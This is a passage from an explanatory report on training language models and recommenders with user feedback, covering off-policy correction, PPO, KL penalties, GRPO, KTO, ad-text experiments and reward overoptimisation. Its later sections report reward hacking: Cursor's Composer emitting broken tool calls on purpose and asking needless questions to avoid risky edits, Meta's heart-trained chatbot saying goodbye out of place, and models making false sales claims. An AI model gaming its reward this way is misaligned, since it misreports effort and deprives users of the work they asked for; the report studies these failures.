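Each update makes the existing logs off-policy, which is why Cursor keeps releasing new checkpoints and collecting new reactions.

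A simulation in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) shows how data logged by an old system can distort what a new one learns. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old system shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner that applies the policy gradient to this log without correction learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. It chooses the items with rewards of 5 and 6 most often, and the best item less than 5% of the time. Its average reward is 5.5, the same as choosing at random.

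The correction multiplies each update by a ratio, as in the headline example:

$$\omega = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{log}}$ is the policy that produced the log. With this weight, the simulated learner finds the best item no matter how skewed the logged data is.

Chen and colleagues needed the correction at YouTube because they couldn't collect fresh data after every update. Their logs arrived hours late and included videos chosen by other recommenders, whose propensities they didn't have. They trained a second output layer to estimate those propensities from the videos users had been shown.

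In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the share of recommendations from outside the most frequently recommended videos. Without it, popular videos stayed popular partly because the previous model had picked them. Users watched 0.53% more videos, but their total watch time didn't change significantly.

Large ratios cause the same noise as small propensities, so the team capped them at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 150, watch time fell by 0.52%. They suggest that a model trained with such large weights can overfit to a few videos that happened to get a high reward.

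YouTube also had to recommend a page of videos at a time. The ordinary correction keeps raising the probability of the best video until little is left for the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each update by $K(1-\pi_\theta(a \mid s))^{K-1}$, where $K$ is roughly the number of videos to choose. With $K = 16$, the update for an unlikely video is about sixteen times as large, but the multiplier falls to about 0.56 once the video's probability reaches 20%, which leaves room for others. The change raised watch time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against adding up such gains, since each improved version became the baseline for the next test.

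### Limiting how far the model moves

Another approach is to keep each update small, so that the latest data stays nearly on-policy. Chen and colleagues rejected this for YouTube, where videos and tastes change too quickly for small steps, but it is common in training language models. The best-known version is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced so that a learner could safely make several passes over the same batch of data. It maximises

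$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho \hat A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage, and $\rho$ is the output's current probability divided by its probability when the model produced it. The clip removes any benefit from moving $\rho$ outside a narrow range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if the model gave a good word a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% in this round doesn't improve the objective. For a bad word, lowering it below 8% doesn't either. The minimum prevents clipping when an update moves a probability in the wrong direction. For example, if a bad word has become more likely, the full penalty still applies.

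Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With no clipping or other limit, it was −0.39, mainly because training on one task produced a policy far worse than random. But clipping is a soft limit, which *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as an approximation to a *trust region*, a strict bound on how much the model may change in one update.

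Because PPO compares the model only with its recent self, many small steps in one direction can still take it a long way. Language-model training therefore often adds a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(s,a)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

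The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own outputs, and $\beta$ controls how strongly it is penalized. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two replies, and one has a reward one point higher. The ideal trained model writes the higher-reward reply $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the other. This ratio is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1, so at the lower $\beta$ the other reply almost never appears.

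Without the penalty, the model can lose any quality that the reward doesn't measure. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives grammatical text as an example. The penalty also limits over-optimisation of a reward model, whose scores become less reliable for text unlike its training data. But it only measures how far the model moves, so it penalises a move towards flattery as much as an equally large move towards accuracy.

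Developers sometimes drop the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out when training a model on maths problems, where a rule-based checker decides whether the answer is right. A model can much more easily get a thumbs-up for the wrong reason, so the case for the penalty is stronger when users supply the reward.

The method in that paper builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO normally estimates its baseline with a second model about as large as the first, which takes a lot of memory. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and uses their average reward instead:

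$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If four answers get rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, and the middle two have no effect. If all four get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question and kept PPO's clipping and a KL penalty.

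They also tried running GRPO in rounds, each with an updated reward model and the latest policy as the new reference model. The KL penalty then limits drift within a round but not across rounds. A company that uses each released chatbot as the reference for the next would have the same problem, and its chatbot could drift far from the original without ever incurring a large penalty.

GRPO is hard to use with live feedback because it compares a group of answers to the same prompt, and a user normally sees one answer and reacts once. For this reason, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open-source attempt to reproduce Cursor's method, used a version of PPO with no baseline model. It relied on clipping and a low learning rate, with no KL penalty. The average score of a small code-completion model rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but the scores came from an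 AI judge instead of programmers, so the result doesn't show how real users would have responded. Teams with a reward model trained on user reactions can still use GRPO, because the reward model can score a group of answers that no user has seen.

### Learning from single thumbs

Thumbs ratings cause a related problem for methods that learn from comparisons. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to reinforcement learning, requires a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up rates only one answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) for ratings of single answers. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

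KTO starts with $h = \log(\pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s))$, which is how much more likely the rated answer has become since training began. It then maximises the average of

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(h - z_0)) & \text{for a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - h)) & \text{for a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

KTO estimates how far the model has drifted overall, the baseline $z_0$, by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. If training has made a liked answer more likely regardless of the prompt, $z_0$ rises too and cancels the gain. The model therefore has to learn what made the answer good for that prompt.

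The S-shaped function $\sigma$ levels off at both ends, so answers that are already very likely or very unlikely under the model have little influence on training. This protects against wrong ratings, such as a thumbs-up pressed by accident on a terrible answer. It can also lead the model to ignore correct ratings that are hard to learn from.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each thumbs-up and each thumbs-down counts, respectively. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight on good examples be 1 to 1.5 times the total on bad ones. If three-quarters of ratings are thumbs-up, as in the Claude conversations mentioned earlier, each thumbs-down should count two to three times as much as a thumbs-up.

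The researchers removed parts of the method in turn and tested each version on school maths problems and a set of harder reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | Maths | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| No baseline $z_0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| No levelling off | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| No reference model (with $\lambda_D$ raised) | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| DPO, for comparison | 40.0 | 44.1 |

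KTO also worked with unbalanced data. In another experiment, it outperformed DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and gave the remaining ones more weight. However, most of the training data came from preference comparisons that the researchers had split into separate good and bad examples. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the minority of users who choose to rate, and KTO doesn't correct for how those users differ from the rest. It also learns from stored answers, which the current model may no longer produce.

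### One step or a whole session

A contextual bandit treats each choice as a separate problem. It assumes that what it shows one visitor has no effect on the next situation it faces, and counts only the immediate reward. A long-horizon objective counts later rewards too, usually at a discount:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0$, this is the one-step objective. Suppose a sensational video earns a reward of 1 and the viewer then leaves, while a quieter one earns 0.6 and leads to two more videos that earn 0.6 each. A one-step learner recommends the sensational video. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the quieter one is worth about 1.63, so the learner recommends it instead.

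Matveev and colleagues trained a music recommender this way on the Yandex logs. Each track earned 1 point for a like and up to 0.1 points for how much of it the user played. With $\gamma$ set to 0.9, a like ten tracks later counted about a third as much as one now. Their model had a higher estimated reward per session than models trained only to predict the next track. That estimate relied partly on a model of how listeners react, and the team did not run a live test.

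The further ahead a system looks, the harder it is to learn from old logs, because the correction multiplies the ratios for every later choice. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the combined weight is about 58. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current choice, which reduces noise but adds some bias, and Matveev and colleagues tried keeping a few more.

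The horizons called "long" in practice are also fairly short. YouTube's reward covered the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation, and the Yandex experiment stopped at the end of a listening session, so neither measured whether the person came back the following week. Counting more of the future can favour recommendations that people later appreciate, but it also rewards a system for changing what they will want.

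## How much does it raise the numbers it aims at?

The recommenders at YouTube and Kuaishou raised watch time or time in the app by less than 1% in most of their live tests. They could only choose among existing videos. A system that writes its own content can adjust more, so it may be able to raise its reward further. Much of the published evidence on such systems comes from advertising, where every ad already has a count of views and clicks.

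### Ad text on Facebook

Facebook advertisers can ask Meta's Text Generation tool to rewrite their ads. A language model suggests variations on their text, and they choose up to five to run. The tool's first models learned by imitating example rewrites. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a later model that Meta trained on clicks.

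The data came from advertisers who had tried several human-written texts for the same ad. The image, title and target audience stayed the same, so the comparison isolated the effect of the text on the click-through rate (clicks divided by views). The team collected about 7 million pairs in which each text had at least 2,000 views, and trained a reward model to predict which text in a pair had the higher rate. A model trained to predict the rates directly was worse at ranking similar texts.

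On pairs it hadn't seen, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No model could have picked every winner, because some had won by luck.

Meta then used PPO to train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \alpha\,\text{length}(y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the advertiser's text, $y$ is the rewrite and $r$ is the reward model's score. The reference model is the imitation model, and the length penalty is included because training without it made the texts too long. Even with both penalties, the text became irrelevant or repetitive after enough training, while its scores kept rising. The team chose an earlier checkpoint, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human comparisons.

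For ten weeks from February 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. After adjustment for differences between advertisers, such as their past click-through rates, click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13%. Without the adjustment, the rates were 3.04% with the imitation model and 3.44% with AdLlama, a difference of 13%. AdLlama very probably increased clicks, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

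Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, but no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations could also explain part of the rise in clicks, because Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best and now had more to choose from.

AdLlama learned in one round from stored results, and clicks on its own texts did not train it further, so it was not part of a live feedback loop. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because AdLlama had learned from click data that the imitation model never saw. Training a model to imitate the most-clicked ads might have produced some of the same gain.

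### Copying winners or learning from comparisons

In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025), Chen, Ren and colleagues tested that alternative at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group. They generated five titles for each of 200,000 products and showed them to shoppers for two weeks alongside the existing human-written titles. When a generated title got a higher click-through rate than the human-written one, they paired the two. They then trained a model on 500,000 such pairs using DPO.

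Most products got few views in two weeks, so many titles won by luck. To reduce the effect of luck, the team ran an identical test in parallel and gave a pair full weight only if the same title won both times. Larger wins also counted for more. A title that won both tests by the largest margin for its product counted four times as much as one that won only one test, by half that margin.

The team then tried several methods on a million other products, with one generated title for each.

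| Method | Generated title beat the human one | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating the style of a strong ad | 48.7% | −0.60% |
| Supervised training on each product's best title | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO with weighted pairs | 60.2% | +4.76% |

Learning from comparisons worked much better than copying winners. But when the company used the method for all its traffic, click-through rate rose by 1.11%, less than a quarter of the gain in the test, and revenue per thousand views rose by 1.02%. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the two click-through gains, which could come from a different mix of products and ad placements.

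In *RELATE* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison for Baidu's search ads, with predicted conversions as the main reward. A conversion is whatever the advertiser wants the user to do after clicking, such as making a purchase or signing up. Compared with an older model, supervised training raised the conversion rate by 5.25% and reinforcement learning raised it by 9.19%. Supervised training alone therefore achieved more than half of the gain.

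A company can also leave the language model unchanged and use live feedback to choose among its outputs. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, for a Meta marketing email with 5.1 million recipients. They tested 40 AI-written versions and 10 human-written ones, using Thompson sampling to send more of the versions that people opened more often. The best AI version had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human one. In two smaller campaigns, the leads were 46.7% and 36.2%.

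These numbers are far larger than AdLlama's, but they come from comparing the best of many AI versions with the best of a few human ones. AI versions took the top six places in the email test, which would happen about 24% of the time if the two groups were equally good. They made up 80% of the top ten, the same as their share of all the versions tested. Much of the benefit may have come from trying many versions.

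The live test mattered because predictions were unreliable. A model trained on past experiments had ranked the versions in advance. The version it ranked first came 43rd out of 50 in the live test, and the winner had been ranked 19th.

### Videos made to fit a viewer's interests

In June 2026, Kuaishou extended the idea to video ads. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts what a viewer wants to see and then makes a video to match.

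The system first represents every existing video as a short code. Half of the code describes the content, such as people and products, and half describes the style, such as pace and mood. A recommender uses a viewer's history to predict the code of a video they would like. A language model turns this code, along with information about the advertised product, into a shot-by-shot script. Three AI agents then plan the visuals, sound and effects, and can revise their work up to twice.

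The main reward comes from users' clicks, likes, saves and purchases. Because these are rare and arrive late, the system adds the reactions that Kuaishou's ranking models predict. Video quality and fit to the viewer's interests act as constraints:

$$R = R_{\text{feedback}} - \lambda_a \max(0, \tau_a - R_a) - \lambda_q \max(0, \tau_q - R_q)$$

$R_a$ measures fit to interests and $R_q$ measures quality. A video loses points for scoring below the threshold $\tau$ on either one but gains nothing for scoring above it. For example, if $\tau_q$ is 0.8 and $\lambda_q$ is 2, a video with a quality score of 0.7 loses 0.2 points. The weights $\lambda$ adjust during training according to how far the videos fall short. For the agents, the team set both thresholds a little over one standard deviation above the average score before reinforcement learning, so a typical video from the earlier model would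 fail.

Each video takes about three minutes to make, while the recommender has about a tenth of a second to respond. The system therefore makes videos in advance and stores them by code. If it has nothing that matches a viewer's predicted interests, it shows the closest video and queues the missing one to be made. The recommender learns continuously from users' reactions, with periodic rounds of reinforcement learning, but the models that make the videos update in periodic batches.

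The full system raised ad revenue by 1.87% over Kuaishou's previous recommender, on a platform with over 400 million daily users. The new codes alone raised it by 0.90%, before the system generated any videos, so generation and the training that came with it account for about half of the gain. Cheng and colleagues don't give the length of the test or a margin of error, so it's hard to tell how reliable that split is.

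### When clicks are scarce

A new product has few clicks to learn from. Alibaba's international division faced this problem with a shopping assistant that suggests follow-up questions for shoppers to click on. In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that clicks are a poor target at this stage. A comparable system had needed more than 20 million user interaction records. Clicks also don't show whether the assistant can answer the question. Shoppers might well click on "Is there an iPhone 15 for 1 peso?" even though the assistant can't give them a useful answer.

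They still used the few clicks they had, first training the model to imitate suggestions that shoppers had chosen. After that, another language model graded each suggestion on whether the assistant could answer it, whether it was factually sound, and whether it added anything to the shopper's request. The reward was the product of the three grades, so a zero on any of them made the whole reward zero. For further training, the team picked live conversations where the model's suggestions received very uneven grades, since these were probably the hardest cases.

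On a test set, the share of requests for which every suggestion met all three criteria rose from 36.7% for the original model to 86.1%. In a live test against another reinforcement-learning version, chat activity rose by 6.81%, the number of buyers by 6.24% and orders by 8.47%. This suggests that better suggestions can also increase sales, but the live test included no click-trained model, so it doesn't show that training on clicks would have done worse.

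### What the tests left out

Most of these tests measured what the company was trying to raise, and much less about what happened to the people who clicked.

| System | Evidence on accuracy | Evidence on purchases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama | No figure, but advertisers chose which texts to run | None | Jiang and colleagues |
| Taobao and Tmall titles | No figure, but the prompt forbade invented details | None; revenue per thousand views rose 1.02% | Chen, Ren and colleagues |
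| Baidu ad text | 94% passed a compliance screen, up from 73% | Conversions rose 9.19% | Wang and colleagues |
| Meta marketing emails | No figure, but people reviewed the texts before launch | None | Lee and colleagues |
| Kuaishou video ads | None | None; ad revenue rose 1.87% | Cheng and colleagues |
| Alibaba shopping suggestions | An AI judge rated 98% factually sound | Orders rose 8.47% | Sun and colleagues |

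Kuaishou's "quality" reward covers the picture, sound and effects, so a video can score well on it and still make a false claim about a product. By contrast, *NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a similar system, includes a check for product accuracy and deceptive patterns before release.

Baidu's experiments give the clearest reason to measure accuracy. The team first trained a model only on length and format, then added a reward for predicted conversions. The predicted conversion rate rose from 0.128% to 0.450%, but a combined score for correctness, relevance and compliance fell from 0.881 to 0.658. A later version with rewards for diversity and those three qualities scored 0.935, but its predicted conversion rate fell to 0.184%. Adding these rewards removed most of the predicted gain, although some of that gain may have come from errors in the prediction model. Models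 have also learned to make false claims in simulated sales.

A system can be trained for accuracy without losing users' approval. *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (2026) describes a question-answering system for advertising that is rewarded for answers that stick to the retrieved evidence and contain valid links. In a live test, the share of answers that users liked rose from 0.21% to 0.27%, and the share they disliked fell from 0.26% to 0.18%.

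More clicks don't always bring an equal rise in purchases. Meta (2026) reports that a new ad-ranking model on Instagram, which it doesn't describe as reinforcement learning, raised click-through rates by 5% and conversions by 3% among targeted users. If those users saw the same number of ads as before, each click became about 2% less likely to lead to a conversion. *MetaStrategy* (2026) reports that in a week-long test of another ranking system in July 2026, clicks rose by 2.11% and the amount people spent rose by 2.83%, but the number of transactions didn't rise.

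None of the six tests in the table reports returns, refunds or complaints, so they can't show whether buyers were satisfied. They also don't show whether the gains last. AdLlama's test ran for ten weeks, which is long for this field, but people tire of ads they see repeatedly. Wang and colleagues warn that training makes this worse by pushing a model towards a few high-scoring phrases, so they penalised repetition.

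A successful test can also overstate the gain to expect when everyone adopts the method. Facebook users have limited attention, so some of the extra clicks on AdLlama's ads may have come at the expense of other advertisers. If so, the gain would shrink once those advertisers had the same tool.

### When a click or purchase is evidence of value

There is a reasonable case for training on engagement anyway. People usually know more about their own needs than an annotator does, and Jiang and colleagues point out that thousands of users effectively rate each ad by clicking or ignoring it. A purchase is stronger evidence than a click because the buyer spends money. If a company ignores users' choices, someone else has to decide what is good for them.

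This argument works best when people know what they're getting, can judge it soon afterwards and can easily go elsewhere, as when someone buys the same coffee every month. A system that leads people to make more of these choices is probably helping them.

A first click on an ad is much weaker evidence, because the person clicks before seeing what it leads to, and the ad's text has shaped what they expect to find. For the same reason, a purchase can reflect a misleading description, and the buyer may not discover the problem until the product arrives. With a supplement or an investment, they may never be sure whether it worked.

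Training on what users do after they click can correct some of this. *HGenPush* (2026) describes Kuaishou's push notifications, which invite people to watch a video. When the team added data on what users did after opening a notification, the share of videos played to the end rose by 0.90% and likes rose by 0.75%, compared with a version trained only on clicks.

Advertisers also have reason to measure more than clicks. Suppose an ad gets 31 clicks and three sales from 1,000 views, and a rewritten version gets 33 clicks and three sales from the same number of views. An advertiser who pays per click now spends about 6% more for each sale. AdLlama's extra clicks were worth paying for only if some of them led to sales, which the ten-week test didn't measure.

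## How do models earn the reward without serving the user?

A model rewarded for clicks can earn its reward by rewriting an ad so that it draws more clicks but no more sales, which does nothing for the advertiser. This can happen with every proxy, since an output can score well either because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. Searching harder for high-scoring outputs therefore finds more overrated ones as well as more good ones.

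### Why a proxy overstates progress

Suppose a chatbot writes four answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Each answer has some true value to the user, $V$, and the reward model makes some error, $X$, so the score is

$$U = V + X$$

Suppose an answer's true value $V$ and the other part of its score, $X$, are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their sum, the score $U$, has variance 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of four draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.03, so the highest score among four answers averages $1.03 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.46$. Because $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution, each contributes half of that score on average. The winning answer's true value therefore averages 0.73, so the user gets half the improvement that the reward model's score indicates.

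Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the version for unequal variances:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V)+\text{Var}(X)}$$

If the error's variance is 4 instead of 1, which may be closer to the truth for something like an emoji reaction, the best of four answers scores 2.30 and is worth 0.46. Returning to equal variances, a larger search looks like this:

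| Answers to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in true value | Gain if the true value were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between score and value keeps growing, but the value never falls, so under these assumptions more optimisation always helps the user a little. Real reward models turn out to be worse than that. Gao and his co-authors let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. True quality, as measured by the large model, rose and then fell. When the small model simply picked the best of $n$ answers, the curve was

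$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results of searches of up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with a different formula. A KL penalty didn't improve the quality available at a given distance and only made training stop sooner.

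More feedback raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the largest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ is larger than about $\log M$, moving further gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The formula fitted the team's experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. But the theory assumes that whoever chooses the comparisons knows nothing yet about which answers are good. A live product keeps collecting reactions to whatever its latest model has started doing,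 so it may be able to go further than the formula suggests.

### When the errors are very large

A *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of fortunes or earthquake sizes, produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is huge, it is usually because one of them is huge.

Suppose a scoring bug adds 100 points to one answer in 10,000, regardless of its quality. A system that accepts only answers scoring above 50 will output only bugged answers, which are no better on average than its answers before training.

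A KL penalty is a weak defence here. Raising the share of bugged answers from 0.01% to 1% lifts the average score by about 1 point and adds 0.036 units of KL divergence. Shifting the whole normal distribution of scores upwards for the same gain adds 0.25, about seven times as much. If the bug were ten times rarer and ten times larger, the same gain would require only about 0.0036.

When the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, there is always a rarer and larger mistake to find. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies can then reach arbitrarily high average scores with almost no KL divergence from the original model and no more true value. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, loosening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit, provided that nothing caps how good an answer can be.

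Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models and found little sign of them. Scores for ordinary generated text looked roughly normal. A computer search for strings that one of the models would overrate did find some with high scores, but they were so unlikely that writing one 1% of the time would require over 13 units of KL divergence, compared with about 10 for choosing the best of 60,000 answers. The independence assumption is harder to defend, and the researchers say it probably fails in practice.

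A developer can also remove the heavy tail by capping the reward, and many live signals are already capped, since a user either gives a heart or doesn't. But a capped reward can still fail if it is steadily biased. In each of the next three cases, the problem was a steady bias towards something the model could easily produce more of, rather than a few extreme scores. The more of a reply the model devotes to that, the less room it has to address the user's question.

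### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can hold a finger on a message to give it a heart, or Love reaction, and do so for about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* used these reactions instead of thumbs ratings, partly because they best predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. It trained its reward model on a million messages, a tenth of them with hearts.

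In a test on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the test showed only that the score tracked hearts when the chatbot wasn't being trained to raise it. The next step was to train the chatbot to raise the score.

The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For each prompt, the model wrote four candidate answers, and training used a KL penalty and favoured the answer the reward model ranked highest. The team gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three versions, as judged by reward models trained on annotators' choices, and varied only the weight on hearts. Meta then compared the versions in an A/B test.

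| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Heart score from the reward model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Meta reports that helpfulness dropped by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The differences between scores are more meaningful. On the usual log-odds reading, a gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time over one from the model trained most heavily on hearts.

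The reward model's score rose by 18% and 33%, more than the hearts did. Selecting responses that the reward model overrates would produce this kind of gap, but the margins of error in the A/B test are wide enough that the gap could be due to chance.

The goodbyes appeared because people tend to press the heart button as they leave. A satisfied user says thanks, the chatbot says goodbye, and the user gives the goodbye a heart, even if what they liked was an answer five messages earlier. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The reward model therefore gave farewells high scores, and the chatbot began saying goodbye at the wrong times. It answered one greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye every time. Both heart-trained versions also asked about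 half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, because questions keep the conversation open.

Goodbyes can account for only a little of the increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" stayed twice as likely to get a heart, their rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would increase hearts by about 2%. Most of the 28% increase probably came from a change of tone. The replies became bubblier, with more encouragement and exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. It's hard to say how much of this served the user, since someone who is lonely or upset may well prefer a warmer reply. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

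Meta saw visible reward hacking only at the 0.3 weight. It seems to have started at a lower weight, since more than half of the rise in "bye" counts had already happened at 0.1. The higher weight added the repetition that makes the problem obvious to someone reading the transcripts.

As a practical remedy, the team tried several weights and kept the lower one. In this experiment, each reward scored answers to its own set of prompts, so a pointless farewell on the hearts prompts was not penalized as unhelpful. The team also proposed counting hearts only when the helpfulness score was also high, which would let a goodbye earn the reward at the end of a conversation but not in the middle of one. It left this change for later work.

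It also isn't clear that more hearts bring more returning users. People who gave hearts unprompted were more likely to come back, but coaxing a heart out of someone doesn't necessarily make them more likely to return. The published A/B results cover hearts but not retention.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions at Cursor

Meta's heart experiment was a single round of training on stored reactions, whereas Cursor trains Composer on live feedback in a loop that takes about five hours. In each cycle, according to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current checkpoint, turns their responses into rewards and updates all of the model's weights. It releases the new checkpoint to users only if a set of coding tests shows no serious regressions.

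In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The team also reports two ways the model earned its reward without doing the work.

Composer acts by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and sometimes it produces a call the software can't execute. Cursor originally discarded those examples from the training data, which made a broken call the one way to fail without a penalty. Suppose completing a task earns +1 and failing earns −1. On a task the model completes 30% of the time, trying earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns neither reward nor penalty. Composer began to emit broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

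Training never rewarded broken calls. They probably became more common because updates lowered the probability of real attempts at hard tasks, and since probabilities must add up to one, outputs left out of the updates became more probable. The fix was to keep broken calls in the data and count them as failures. A broken call on a hard task then earns −1, which makes trying the better choice.

The other problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and when it asked a question instead, there was no code to mark down. This problem was subtler because asking a clarifying question is often good behaviour.

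Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward made asking safer than editing, however rarely the model edited. Cursor Tab also gets zero reward for showing no suggestion, but showing one has a higher expected reward once it is likely enough to be accepted. Composer's incentive never reversed in this way, so its editing rate would have kept falling steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but did not publish the new formula.

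A model can also make its metrics look better by asking questions instead of making edits it is unsure about. A larger share of its edits will survive, and it will respond faster because a question is quicker to write than a code change. Jackson and colleagues don't report an editing rate with their A/B results, so readers can't check whether this contributed to them. The fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is some evidence that it didn't, since people tend to complain when they ask for code and get a question.

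Similar things happen in simulated training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the next version started leaving long reasoning in code comments and at times stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team watches for such habits and occasionally adds a reward to correct them.

### Version 12 of Meta's character chatbots

Meta's character chatbots, which people create and talk to on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, learn more slowly, mainly from annotators who pick the more engaging of two replies. Nie and colleagues judged each new version in a week-long A/B test by engagement breadth, which is how regularly people used the chatbots, and engagement depth, which is how much they used them if they used them at all.

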